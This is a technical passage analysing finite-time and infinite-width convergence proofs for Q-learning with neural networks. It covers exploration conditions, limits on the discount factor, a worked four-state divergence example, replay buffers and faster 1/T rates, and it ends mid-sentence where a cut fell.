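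The term g_lin − ḡ_lin is noise, and it is biased because the data are correlated. Xu and Gu assume that, from any starting state, the distribution of the state after t steps is within total variation distance λρ^t of the stationary distribution, for some λ > 0 and ρ < 1. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time τ* is the first t at which λρ^t is no larger than the step size.

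As in the correlated-data proof of Cai and colleagues, the proof replaces the current weights with those from τ* steps earlier. The current sample's remaining dependence on those earlier weights is of order η. Over τ* steps of length about η√m, the weights move at most about ητ*√m. This changes the inner product by at most about √m times that distance, so the total bias is of order mητ*, up to logarithmic factors.

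For example, if a two-state process stays in its current state with probability 0.99 and otherwise switches, its distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is 0.5 × 0.98^t. With m = 10,000, a million training steps and β = 0.1, the step size in the proof is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so τ* is 684 steps. The factor τ*/(β²√T) in the theorem is 68, even without the logarithms and the constant C₁. It falls below 1 only after about ten billion training steps.

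The assumption excludes a process that cycles through its states in a fixed order, because its state always depends on where it started. The proof also requires the policy π to stay fixed. Practical agents mostly take the action with the highest value under the current network, so their policy and its stationary distribution change with every update.

The remaining part, ḡ_lin, makes the progress. Under the exploration condition, its inner product with θ − θ* exceeds that of the average update at θ* by at least β times the mean squared difference between the current linearised network and the limit point. The average update at θ* can only add to this, because θ* is the limit point. This is the one-point monotonicity of the earlier proofs, with β as its factor. Adding up the steps gives

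average error ≤ D²/(2βηT) + (linearisation error)/β + Cmητ*/β

up to logarithms, where D is the initial distance to θ* and D² is at most about 1/m. The step size η = 1/(2βm√T) makes both terms that contain η fall like 1/√T.

### The step size and the approximation error

The step size in the theorem is 1/(2βmT), but the proof has √T in place of T. With the theorem's step size, the term D²/(2βηT) becomes mD², which does not fall as T grows. For example, when a single prediction is fitted to a fixed target, the gradient has length √m, so each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηm. For β = 0.5 and the theorem's step size, that factor is 1 − 1/T, so about 37% of the error remains after T steps, however large T is. With the proof's step size, the factor is 1 − 1/√T, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ of the error remains after 10,000 steps. The T in the theorem is probably a misprint, and the stated rate applies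 to the step size in the proof.

A more serious gap concerns the approximation error. To get from the limit point to Q*, line (6.13) of the proof states that

(1−γ)|Q_lim(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ |ΠQ*(s,a) − Q*(s,a)|

at each state-action pair, where Q_lim is the limit point. Xu and Gu derive this by treating the Bellman operator followed by Π as a γ-contraction at each pair separately. But the Bellman operator contracts the largest error over all pairs, while Π is guaranteed not to increase mean squared distances. Neither property holds pair by pair, and combining them does not give a contraction in either norm.

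Line (6.13) fails in a small example with linear features. The example has three states with one action each, γ = 0.5, and a next state that is always uniformly random. The rewards are 1, −7 and 6. They average zero, so the expected future value is zero and Q* equals the rewards. The approximating function is w times a feature with the values 1, 1 and 2. The best fit to Q* is w = 1, which is exactly right in the first state. The limit point solves 6 + (8/3)w − 6w = 0, which gives w = 1.8 and an error of 0.8 in the first state, where line (6.13) allows none. The mean squared statement still holds here, since the root-mean-square error is 5.29 at the limit point and 5.16 for the best fit.

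The exploration condition can repair the argument, with a different constant. Write ‖·‖ for the root mean square over the data, and let E_max be the root mean square, over states, of the largest error of ΠQ* at any action. Both Q_lim and ΠQ* are projections, of the Bellman operator applied to Q_lim and to Q* respectively. The projection does not increase their distance, and the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so

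‖Q_lim − ΠQ*‖ ≤ γ‖max |Q_lim − Q*|‖ ≤ γ‖max |Q_lim − ΠQ*|‖ + γE_max

where the maxima are over actions. Both functions in the first term on the right are expressible, so the exploration condition bounds that term by α^(−1/2)‖Q_lim − ΠQ*‖. Moving it to the left gives ‖Q_lim − ΠQ*‖ ≤ γE_max/β. If π takes every action with a probability of at least p, then E_max is at most ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖/√p, and therefore

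‖Q_lim − Q*‖ ≤ (1 + γ/(β√p)) ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖

The theorem has the same form, but the factor now depends on β and on the rarest action. The condition also implies that αγ² is at most 1, because the largest squared value over actions is at least the average under π. So β is at most 1−γ, and 1/β² in the training term is at least 1/(1−γ)².

### What the exploration condition requires

The condition goes back to Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, who used it to prove that linear Q-learning converges. It compares two matrices. Σ_π is the average of φφᵀ over the states and actions that π visits, where φ is the feature vector. Σ*(θ) is the same average with each action replaced by the one that is greedy for the weights θ. Xu and Gu use the network's starting gradients as features, divide both matrices by m, and require

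Σ_π − αγ²Σ*(θ) ≻ 0 for all θ

The symbol ≻ 0 means that the matrix is positive definite, i.e. its quadratic form is positive for every nonzero vector. The greedy action here is the one with the largest absolute value of φ·θ.

In terms of functions, let v be any change in the weights and h(s,a) the resulting change in the linearised network's output. The condition then becomes

E[h(s,a)²] > αγ² E[max h(s,b)²]

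where π chooses a and the maximum is over all actions b. Training corrects errors at the pairs that π visits, but the targets depend on errors at the greedy actions. The condition keeps the second kind of error from being much larger than the first.

Cai and colleagues' condition is E[(f₁−f₂)²] ≥ (γ+ν)²E[(max f₁ − max f₂)²]. The maxima of two functions differ by no more than the functions do at some action, so Xu and Gu's condition implies this one with γ+ν = γ√α. The progress factor ν/(γ+ν) then equals β. Xu and Gu note that their proof also works under this weaker condition.

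Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* that the condition Melo and colleagues originally published lacked a factor of 2. A corrected version from November 2026 requires Σ_π to exceed 2γ²Σ*(θ). If the features have the same length for all actions, both matrices have the same trace, so γ must be below 1/√2. Melo and colleagues now write that such a condition "will seldom be met in practice". The missing factor does not affect Xu and Gu's analysis, because they bound the difference between the maxima directly by the largest absolute difference over actions.

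Another defect of the condition is that no ReLU network with two or more trained layers satisfies it as written, whatever the width, policy or discount factor. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged, because σ(2z) = 2σ(z). For example, the network w₂·max(0, w₁x) with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 has gradient (3x, 2x) for positive x and zero for negative x. Moving the weights in the direction (2, −3) therefore leaves the output unchanged to first order at every input, since 6x − 6x = 0. In a larger network, the direction (W₁, −W₂), with all other layers unchanged, does the same. Both matrices in the condition give zero in that direction, so their difference cannot be positive definite.

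The proof needs only the non-strict inequality, since a direction that changes no output does not weaken a bound on outputs. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the non-strict version in its theorem on neural Q-learning. The defect matters more for Xu and Gu's plan, mentioned in their conclusion, to remove the projection with the methods of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues prove a rate of about log T/T for linear Q-learning on correlated data without a projection, but their proof requires a strict margin in every weight direction, and the rescaling direction has none.

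### The limit on the discount factor

Even the non-strict condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the state space is finite and the linearised network can express a function h that equals 1 at one state-action pair (s,a) and 0 everywhere else. If the agent spends a share μ(s) of its time in state s, the left side of the condition is μ(s)π(a|s), because h counts only when π takes action a there. The maximum over actions is 1 in that state, so the right side is αγ²μ(s). The condition therefore requires

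π(a|s) ≥ αγ²

If the network can express such a function for every action in s, each action must have probability at least αγ². The probabilities add up to 1, so the number of actions times αγ² is at most 1. Since α is above 1, γ must be below 1/√(number of actions).

| Actions | γ must be below | Weight of a reward 10 steps later, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
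| 18 | 0.24 | 0.0000005 |

Chen and colleagues proved the same limit for linear Q-learning with as many independent features as state-action pairs. Practitioners commonly use γ = 0.99, which is above the limit even for two actions.

A small projection ball does not help, because both sides of the condition scale with h², so the size of a bump at one pair does not matter. Cai and colleagues' version is slightly more lenient. It requires π(a|s) ≥ (γ+ν)² only for actions that some function in the ball makes greedy in s, because a bump at (s,a) changes the maximum only where a is already the greedy action. But if no function in the ball makes an action greedy, the network cannot learn that this action is best.

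More width makes the condition harder to meet, since a wider network can usually express more sharply localised functions. The limit can also apply to networks that are not table-like, such as the many Q-networks that have one output per action, each with its own trainable bias. Raising the bias for action a by 1 raises that action's output by 1 in every state and leaves the other outputs unchanged. The condition then requires π to take a in at least a fraction αγ² of all steps. Summing this requirement over all actions gives the same limit on γ, even for a very small network.

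At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues consider a single feature, where a policy that always takes the action with the largest squared feature satisfies their condition for any γ below 1. Xu and Gu describe the idea behind the condition as keeping the data policy close to the greedy policy. This is possible with a single feature because the action with the largest squared output is the same for all weights. A flexible network has a different greedy policy for each setting of its weights, and the condition must hold for all of them at once.

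### Convergence outside the condition

Q-learning can converge even when the condition is violated. A table can express every one-pair function, so it violates the condition at γ = 0.99 with two actions. Watkins and Dayan nevertheless proved that tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. Their proof does not rely on comparing mean squared errors at visited and greedy actions.

Chen and colleagues tested their convergence condition on a version of Baird's example with seven states, two actions and 14 features. Because the data policy took both actions equally often, the condition held only up to γ ≈ 0.7. With a step size of 0.01, the weights converged at γ = 0.7 and at 0.9, well outside the condition, but diverged at 0.97.

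*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) derives a finite-time bound from a different condition. On average, each update multiplies the error by one of a set of matrices, depending on which actions are greedy. The bound requires the set's joint spectral radius, the largest long-run growth factor per step over all sequences of these matrices, to be below 1. This condition does cover the tabular case. If the least-visited state-action pair gets a share d of the visits, each matrix multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − ηd(1−γ), so the joint spectral radius is below 1. For a neural network, it is hard to show that the linearised updates meet this condition.

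Liu and colleagues' 2025 analysis of linear Q-learning avoids such conditions by making the policy that collects the data depend on the weights. The agent explores uniformly with probability ε and otherwise uses a softmax policy. When the weights are large, the policy divides them by their length, so only their direction matters. If the softmax is sharp enough and ε is small, the agent mostly takes the greedy action, so the action in the target is usually the one it takes next. The argument for evaluating a fixed policy on its own data then nearly applies, and it gives a net pull towards zero when the weights are large.

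The weights therefore approach a bounded set without a projection, a target network or independent samples. However, the exploration rate ε must be below (1−γ)²/((1−γ)² + γ²), which for γ = 0.99 is about one exploratory step in 10,000.

The bounded set can also be very large. With seven states, two actions, 14 features of length at most 1, and rewards between −1 and 1, the proof's limit on the mean squared length of the weights is at least 16C²/c², where C is about 488 and c, the strength of the pull, is at most 0.01/14. This limit allows the weights a typical length of more than two million, although the correct values never exceed 100. In practice the weights can stay far smaller. Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm on Baird's example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, which is a thousand times more exploration than the theorem allows, and the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs.

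Q-learning converges to Q* with tables, but there is reason to expect a weaker result with general linear features. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kane and others that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is exactly linear in the given features, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to solve every such problem.

The theorem also does not carry over directly to a linearised network. The strength of the pull is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, and the rescaling direction makes that eigenvalue zero. Updates never move the weights along such a direction, so a proof could leave it out. The proof would then depend on the smallest remaining eigenvalue, which is at most 1/N if the features have length at most 1 and N independent directions are left.

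## The infinite-width limit, and when it behaves like a table

Both Cai and colleagues and Xu and Gu assume an exploration condition because Q-learning on a linearised network can diverge. An example with four states shows that it can diverge even when the network is infinitely wide. People often argue that enough width ensures convergence, because an infinitely wide network can represent any table of values for finitely many state-action pairs, and Q-learning on a table converges for every γ below 1. Most steps of this argument are correct, but it does not follow that Q-learning on the wide network converges too.

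### The case for table-like learning

Suppose there are N state-action pairs with distinct input vectors x₁ to x_N, and let K be the N×N matrix of kernel values K(x_i, x_j). The argument requires K to be positive definite, and therefore invertible. Moving the weights of the linearised network by c₁∇Q(x₁) + … + c_N∇Q(x_N) changes the outputs at the N inputs by Kc, so choosing c = K⁻¹y produces any desired vector of changes y. The linearised network can therefore represent every table, including Q*, with zero approximation error.

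Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021), in *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, prove that K is positive definite for a network with one hidden layer,

Q(x) = (1/√m) Σ C_r σ(w_r·x)

in which training changes both the output weights C_r and the input weights w_r. At infinite width its kernel is

K(x,x̄) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x̄)] + E[C²σ′(w·x)σ′(w·x̄)] x·x̄

where the averages are over the random starting weights. The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. The first term contributes E[(Σ z_i σ(w·x_i))²] to the quadratic form zᵀKz. This is zero only if some fixed combination of the functions σ(w·x_i) vanishes for every w, which cannot happen if σ is smooth, bounded and not a polynomial and the inputs point in distinct directions. Opposite inputs have to count as the same direction here. With σ = tanh, for example, Q(−x)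 = −Q(x), so the network cannot choose the two values separately.

St-Arnaud and colleagues state the corresponding result for ReLU networks with at least one hidden layer. (A single hidden layer without bias terms remains subject to the restriction on opposite inputs described earlier.)

The argument would be complete if the targets were fixed, as in ordinary regression, where Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that the infinitely wide network reaches zero training error on distinct inputs. In Q-learning, the targets change with the network's own outputs, so a proof has to account for how those outputs change during training.

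### An equation for the outputs

An update at x with temporal-difference error δ changes the value at x̄ by ηK(x̄,x)δ, where η is the step size. If a share d(x) of all updates goes to x, the average change at x̄ per update is

η Σ K(x̄,x) d(x) [(𝒯Q)(x) − Q(x)]

where the sum is over all pairs x, and 𝒯 now denotes the Bellman operator. Measure time so that 1/η updates take one unit, and let the step size shrink to zero. The outputs then follow the differential equation

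dQ/dt = K·D·(𝒯Q − Q)

Here Q is the list of all N values, and D is the diagonal matrix of the sampling frequencies d(x).

For a table, K is the identity matrix. Each table entry moves towards its own target at a speed d(x) and affects other entries only through their targets. If K is diagonal with unequal positive entries, the speeds change but the contraction argument for tables still works. If K has nonzero off-diagonal entries, an error at one pair also directly moves the values at other pairs.

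In a finite network K changes as the weights move, so the equation is only approximate. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos show that it becomes exact at infinite width. They use a step size proportional to 1/m and count m updates as one unit of time. Each update moves a single weight by about m^(−3/2), so the weight moves by about m^(−1/2) in one unit of time, which vanishes as m grows. Added up across the network, these small movements still change the output by an amount of order 1. The sampling noise also disappears. Even a short interval of time contains many samples, and the network barely changes during it, so the share of samples at each pair approaches d(x).

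Their theorem covers data from a single continuous run in which the agent chooses actions uniformly at random. It requires a finite state space, which the thin-band assumption of Cai and colleagues rules out, and it uses no projection ball. On any fixed time interval, the network's outputs converge in distribution to the solution of the equation, which starts from a random Gaussian function. The interval's length is set before the width goes to infinity, and the proof's constants may depend on it. The theorem therefore does not give the width or the number of updates needed for a given accuracy, which a finite-time bound would.

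### Why convergence needs a small discount factor

The outputs stop changing when K·D·(𝒯Q − Q) = 0. If K is positive definite and every pair has a positive sampling frequency, K and D are invertible, so the equation reduces to 𝒯Q = Q, whose only solution is Q*. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos point out that this proves the outputs converge to Q* if they converge, but does not prove that they converge.

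They prove that the outputs do converge when

γ < 2/(1+n)

where n is the number of actions. The limit is 0.67 for two actions, 0.4 for four and about 0.11 for 18. They write that they tried to extend the result to all γ below 1 and did not succeed.

The proof follows the quantity

E = ½φᵀK⁻¹φ, with φ = Q − Q*

which is half the squared length of the shortest weight change that would remove the error φ. Let G(x) be the expected difference, at the state that follows x, between the maximum of Q over actions and the maximum of Q*. Since 𝒯Q* = Q*, the vector 𝒯Q − Q equals γG − φ. Differentiating E and inserting the output equation gives

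dE/dt = φᵀK⁻¹·K·D(γG − φ) = −Σ dφ² + γ Σ dφG

where the sums are over all pairs. The kernel has cancelled, so whether E falls depends only on the sampling frequencies, the transitions and γ.

It remains to bound the last term, which comes from the moving targets. G² is at most the expected value of the largest φ² at the next state. That largest value is at most the sum of φ² over the n actions, each of which the agent takes with probability 1/n. If the next state also has the same distribution as the current one, it follows that Σ dG² ≤ n Σ dφ². Sirignano and Spiliopoulos then replace the product φG by half the sum of the two squares, which gives

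dE/dt ≤ −[1 − γ(1+n)/2] Σ dφ²

The bracket is positive exactly when γ < 2/(1+n), and E then falls at least exponentially.

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz at this last step bounds Σ dφG by √n Σ dφ². The bracket becomes 1 − γ√n, which extends the result to the slightly wider range γ < 1/√n. The exploration condition also implies this limit.

With one action, or when the algorithm evaluates a fixed policy on that policy's own data, n is 1 and both limits allow every γ below 1. This holds for any positive definite kernel, however large its off-diagonal entries. *Weak Convergence Analysis of Online Neural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) gives a related result for a method in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their values. At infinite width, the critic's estimates converge to the values of the current policy. The analysis does not extend to networks of large but finite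 width.

The classical proof for tables has no such limit on γ and allows any positive sampling frequencies, but it requires a diagonal kernel. Neither argument covers a non-diagonal kernel with arbitrary sampling frequencies.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove convergence for every γ up to and including 1 if the task ends after a known number of steps J. Their network then has separate output weights for each step. The final reward is a known function of the last state, so the values one step before the end have fixed targets, and learning them is ordinary regression. Once these values have settled, the values two steps before the end have nearly fixed targets, and the same argument applies to each earlier step. No value is used to compute its own target, even indirectly, so errors cannot feed back on themselves.

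### How off-diagonal entries break the contraction

The condition that Achiam and colleagues derived for the off-diagonal entries comes from comparing two value functions before and after one averaged update with a fixed kernel. Let D_max be the largest gap between the two functions, and let d_i be the sampling frequency of pair i. After the update, the gap at pair i is at most D_max times

1 − (1−γ)ηK_ii d_i + (1+γ)η Σ |K_ij| d_j

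where the sum is over all pairs j other than i, and ηK_ii d_i is below 1. The pair's own update closes part of the gap, but only with the factor 1−γ, because its target can differ by up to γD_max. An update at another pair j may push in the wrong direction. The predictions at j can differ by D_max and the targets by γD_max in the opposite direction, which gives the factor 1+γ. For γ = 0.99, the ratio of these two factors is the 1/199 given earlier.

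The bound assumes that all these errors push the same way, which is often too pessimistic, but Achiam and colleagues also describe a case in which they do. Suppose some state-action pairs are missing from the data. In a table, their values stay where they started, and the values that depend on them are inaccurate but bounded. A network that generalises strongly also changes the values of the missing pairs whenever it updates the others. If those values rise, so do the targets of the pairs that lead to them, and the next updates raise the missing pairs' values again.

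More width makes the kernel constant during training, but not diagonal. Achiam and colleagues measured the kernels of randomly initialised networks with one to four hidden layers and 32 to 256 units per layer, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated walking tasks. The average size of the off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal ones showed no clear relationship with width, but it tended to rise with depth and was commonly highest in ReLU networks.

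*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a condition under which linear Q-learning with a fixed data policy converges. The condition covers both tables and some linear models. The average update of the weights can be written as a constant vector plus a matrix times the weights. In each row of that matrix, the diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. A table satisfies the condition if every state-action pair has a positive sampling frequency, since the entries of each row then add up to −(1−γ) times that frequency.

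An over-parameterised linear model can never satisfy the diagonal dominance condition, because a matrix that satisfies it always has an inverse and the model's update matrix does not. The update depends on the weights only through the N values, so its matrix has rank at most N, which is less than the number of weights. Lim and Lee show that pulling the weights towards zero strongly enough makes the condition hold. This changes the solution, and for a table it has the same effect as a smaller discount factor.

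### Four states on which the wide network diverges

The following example shows that a wide network can diverge, which does not follow from the failure of these proofs alone. The example has four states, one action, γ = 0.9 and zero rewards, so the correct values are all zero. The inputs are unit vectors in a plane, at the angles shown (in radians).

| State | Angle of the input | Next state | Share of updates |
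|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 3 | +π/3 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −π/3 | 4 | 0.05 |

The network is the two-layer ReLU network of Cai and colleagues, whose infinite-width kernel is ½ cos θ·(1 − θ/π) for two inputs at an angle θ. Dropping the factor of ½ only rescales time. The entries are

- K = 1 for each state with itself
- K₁₂ = cos(0.2)·(1 − 0.2/π) = 0.918
- K₁₃ = K₂₄ = 0.408, for an angle of π/3 − 0.1
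- K₁₄ = K₂₃ = 0.261, for an angle of π/3 + 0.1
- K₃₄ = −½ × ⅓ = −0.167

This matrix is positive definite, so the network can represent every table of four values.

Now let the values be (v, −v, w, −w). The example is symmetric under a reflection that swaps state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, so the values keep this form throughout training. The temporal-difference error is 0.9w − v at state 1 and 0.9w − w = −0.1w at state 3. The errors at states 2 and 4 are the negatives of these.

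Updates at states 1 and 2 partly cancel, because their errors have opposite signs and their inputs are similar. Together they act on v with a strength of 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 and on w with a strength of 0.408 − 0.261 = 0.147. Updates at states 3 and 4 act on w with a strength of 1 + 0.167 = 1.167 and on v with a strength of 0.147. Multiplying by the sampling shares and the errors gives

dv/dt = 0.45 × 0.082 × (0.9w − v) + 0.05 × 0.147 × (−0.1w) = −0.0370v + 0.0326w

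dw/dt = 0.45 × 0.147 × (0.9w − v) + 0.05 × 1.167 × (−0.1w) = −0.0661v + 0.0537w

The coefficients on the right come from unrounded kernel entries. They form a 2×2 matrix with a trace of −0.0370 + 0.0537, or about +0.017, and a determinant of −0.0370 × 0.0537 + 0.0326 × 0.0661, or about +0.00017. Its eigenvalues are 0.0083 ± 0.0099i. Their real part is positive, so the errors grow as they oscillate, doubling in size about every 83 units of time.

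For a table with the same data, the equations are dv/dt = 0.45(0.9w − v) and dw/dt = −0.005w. Both eigenvalues, −0.45 and −0.005, are negative, so both errors decay to zero. With a step size of 0.1, one unit of time is ten updates. Starting from v = w = 1, the two systems develop as follows.

| Time | Wide network: v | Wide network: w | Table: v | Table: w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
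| 100 | −1.2 | −2.8 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 300 | −14.5 | −16.2 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 201 | 240 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The divergence comes from the ratio of 0.147 to 0.082. States 1 and 2 have almost the same input, so the difference between their values is hard to change. Each update that changes it also changes the difference between the values of states 3 and 4, by about 1.8 times as much. The targets for states 1 and 2 then move away faster than the predictions approach them. The corresponding ratio was 2 in the two-state example, where the network had only one weight and could not correct the values separately. Here the values diverge even though the network has infinitely many weights.

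If the targets were fixed numbers, the same network would learn them from the same data, and the corresponding errors would shrink at rates of 0.072 and 0.023 per unit of time. The network therefore has enough capacity, and K is well enough conditioned for ordinary regression. The instability appears only when the targets depend on the values that the updates change.

Adding units does not help either, because a finite network's kernel approaches this infinite-width kernel as the width grows. If the network is wide enough, its eigenvalues are close to those above, and the errors grow in the same way until the weights have moved too far for the linearisation to hold.

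Whether the errors grow depends on the sampling shares and the discount factor. If states 1 and 2 each get a share a of the updates and states 3 and 4 each get a share b, the trace is 0.050a − 0.117b and the determinant stays positive, so the errors grow only if states 1 and 2 together receive more than about 70% of the updates. With equal shares, the values converge to zero even though the condition of Achiam and colleagues still fails. In the row for state 1, the off-diagonal entries add up to 1.59 times the diagonal entry, while the condition allows at most 0.053 times for γ = 0.9. With the original shares, the errors grow only if the discount factor is above about 0.77.

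### Which assumption fails, and why replay buffers break it

The example has only one action, so the proof by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos would cover γ = 0.9 if the samples came from a stationary distribution, but they don't. The process leaves states 1 and 2 after one step and never returns, so every stationary distribution puts all its weight on states 3 and 4. Here 90% of the updates start in states 1 and 2, while every next state is 3 or 4. The proof requires Σ dG² to be no larger than Σ dφ², but when v is zero, for example, Σ dG² is w² and Σ dφ² is only 0.1w².

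The same equations arise when the algorithm draws its training data at random from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, in each of two states, L and R, and neither action changes the state. Let inputs 1 and 2 now be action A in L and in R, and inputs 3 and 4 be action B in L and in R. The algorithm evaluates a policy that always takes B, but the buffer comes from an older policy that took A 90% of the time and visited both states equally. All the targets then use the value of B, and the sampling shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The temporal-difference errors are also the same as before, so the values diverge in the same way.

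In this version, the shares of L and R in the buffer match a stationary distribution of the evaluated policy, but the actions do not match that policy. The algorithm rarely corrects its estimate for B but uses it in every target. A buffer has this problem whenever the current policy prefers actions that older policies seldom took.

The example also applies to Q-learning. If B gives a reward of 1 and A gives 0, Q* is 10 for B and 9 for A. Close to Q*, the greedy action is B in both states, so the deviations from Q* follow the equations for v and w. Q* is then the only point where the outputs could stop changing, but small deviations from it grow.

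Some replay buffers further change how often each transition is sampled. St-Arnaud and colleagues store each distinct transition only once, so a transition the agent makes constantly gets the same weight as one it made once. Prioritised replay samples transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often. Neither method is designed to reproduce a stationary distribution. St-Arnaud and colleagues also hold the targets fixed between refreshes, which is a separate source of stability.

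Uniformly random actions do not remove the problem, but they move it to larger discount factors. Let the agent choose A and B equally often, and let the state switch between L and R with a probability of 1% at each step, whatever the action. A single long run then visits all four pairs equally often, and its samples approach a stationary distribution from any starting state. With γ = 0.99, the next state contributes 0.99 × (0.99 − 0.01)w = 0.970w to the target error. The trace is

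0.25 × [0.970 × 0.147 − 0.030 × 1.167 − 0.082] ≈ +0.006

and the determinant is again positive, so deviations from Q* grow.

These data meet all of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos's sampling assumptions, but their theorem does not cover this network because they train both layers and require a smooth, bounded activation function. Still, the example proves that their convergence result cannot be extended to every γ below 1 for the ReLU kernel used here. A stationary distribution is enough for convergence with a single action, or when a fixed policy is evaluated on its own data, but not for Q-learning with several actions.

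### One-hot inputs and other ways to keep the contraction

The network of Cai and colleagues behaves exactly like a table when its inputs are one-hot. Each input then has a 1 in the position for its own state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. Any two different inputs are perpendicular, so cos θ is zero and the kernel entry between them is zero.

This does not depend on infinite width. At the i-th one-hot input, the output is

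(1/√m) Σ b_r max(0, w_ri)

where w_ri is the i-th coordinate of the weight vector w_r. Two different pairs have no trainable weight in common, so the network is a table with m adjustable numbers behind each entry. In the infinite-width limit, all the diagonal entries of the kernel are equal, and the output equation is the table's equation up to a change of time scale. In the four-state example, one-hot inputs would make both v and w shrink to zero. The price is that an update at one pair does not improve the estimate at any other, although generalising between states is the usual reason for using a network.

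Training the output layer as well can remove this property, because every pair uses the same output weights. St-Arnaud and colleagues scale their ReLU kernel so that its diagonal entries are 1. For perpendicular inputs, their formula gives an entry of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, with one hidden layer and about 0.23 with two. A fully trained ReLU network therefore does not behave like a table, even with one-hot inputs. With tanh units and one hidden layer, the infinite-width kernel is still diagonal if the starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero, because the average of tanh(w_i)tanh(w_j) is then zero for different coordinates i and j.

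Another approach is to keep informative inputs and change the update. Achiam and colleagues' PreQN algorithm computes the kernel matrix for each batch of training data and multiplies the temporal-difference errors by its inverse, or by a least-squares substitute if the matrix has no inverse. For small steps, the values in the batch move directly towards their targets, as they would in a table. Applying this method to all four states of the example at once would cancel K and remove the divergence.

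On five simulated control tasks, PreQN trained stably without a target network when the units used a sine function. It outperformed two standard algorithms on some tasks and did worse on others. With ReLU units, it occasionally diverged. Its correction applies only within a batch, so an update can still disturb the values of state-action pairs outside the batch. A lower learning rate prevented the divergence but noticeably reduced performance. The extra computation made PreQN more than 50% slower than the paper's implementation of one of the standard algorithms.

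*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) uses an approximation that preserves the contraction, an idea Geoffrey Gordon introduced in 1995. One operator turns a set of coefficients into a Q-function, and another turns an updated Q-function back into coefficients by taking weighted averages over the data. Neither can increase the largest difference between two functions, so combining them with 𝒯 still gives a contraction with factor γ.

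Wang proves that the largest error in the coefficients falls as 1/√n after n steps of a single run, up to logarithmic factors. The data policy must stay fixed and explore the whole state space, but γ can take any value below 1. The method can also train the output layer of a pretrained network whose other weights stay frozen. The bound then depends on how many clearly different response patterns the last hidden layer contains, and adding units that respond like existing ones does not weaken it. The algorithm converges to the fixed point of the combined operator, which matches Q* only as closely as the two averaging operators allow.

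## Faster rates and smaller widths

The bounds of Cai and colleagues and of Xu and Gu decrease as 1/√T, and they shrink slowly as the network widens. Later proofs improve both the rate in T and the dependence on width. Zhifa Ke, Zaiwen Wen and Junyu Zhang's *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* proves a rate of 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for deep networks that learn from a single run. This rate depends on an eigenvalue that stays bounded away from zero only if there are finitely many distinct inputs, and the paper's Q-learning theorem still requires the exploration condition.

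### Ignoring weight changes that have no effect

In the earlier proofs, an average update reduces the squared distance to the limit point by an amount proportional to the predictions' mean squared error. This guarantees little progress when the predictions are almost right but the weights are still far from the limit point. This often happens in wide networks, because they have far more weights than inputs, and most changes to the weights leave every prediction unchanged.

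Let Σ be the average of ∇Q∇Qᵀ over the training data, with the gradients taken at the starting weights. If the weights move by v, the mean squared change in the linearised network's output is vᵀΣv. When Σv = 0, the output stays the same at every visited input. Ke and colleagues ignore such directions when they measure the distance to the limit point. In the remaining directions, vᵀΣv is at least λ₀‖v‖², where λ₀ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ, so a large distance implies a large prediction error.

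Suppose there is one input, the network computes θ₁ + θ₂, and the correct value is 3. Σ has eigenvalue 2 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). The current weights are (5, 1), which give the value 6. Their squared distance to the solution (0, 3) is 29, but training never reduces the 24.5 of it that lies along (1, −1). Ke and colleagues instead compare the weights with the solution that has the same component along (1, −1), which is (3.5, −0.5). That squared distance is 4.5, which equals the squared error of 9 divided by λ₀ = 2. In a real network the comparison point shifts a little as the weights move, but all such points give the same linearised function.

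### The 1/T theorem

The network has any number of layers L, each of width m, and a smooth activation function such as ELU or GELU, so the theorem does not cover ReLU. The policy that collects the data is fixed, its state distribution approaches the stationary one geometrically, and the projection ball has a constant radius. For Q-learning, Ke and colleagues also assume the exploration condition in its non-strict form, which gives the same progress factor β as in Xu and Gu's proof.

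Let z_t be the squared distance after t steps, measured as above. Without the linearisation error and the bias from correlated data, the proof gives

z_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2ηβλ₀)z_t + Cη²

where η is the step size and C is a constant. Each step now removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, so the step size can shrink faster than 1/√T. With η = 1/(2βλ₀(t+1)), the factor in front of z_t is t/(t+1), and multiplying both sides by t+1 gives

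(t+1)z_{t+1} ≤ t·z_t + C/(4β²λ₀²(t+1))

Adding up the steps cancels everything on the left except T·z_T, so z_T is at most C(1 + log T)/(4β²λ₀²T).

With the omitted errors restored, the theorem bounds the mean squared difference between the linearised network at the final weights and the limit point. With high probability over the starting weights, it is at most

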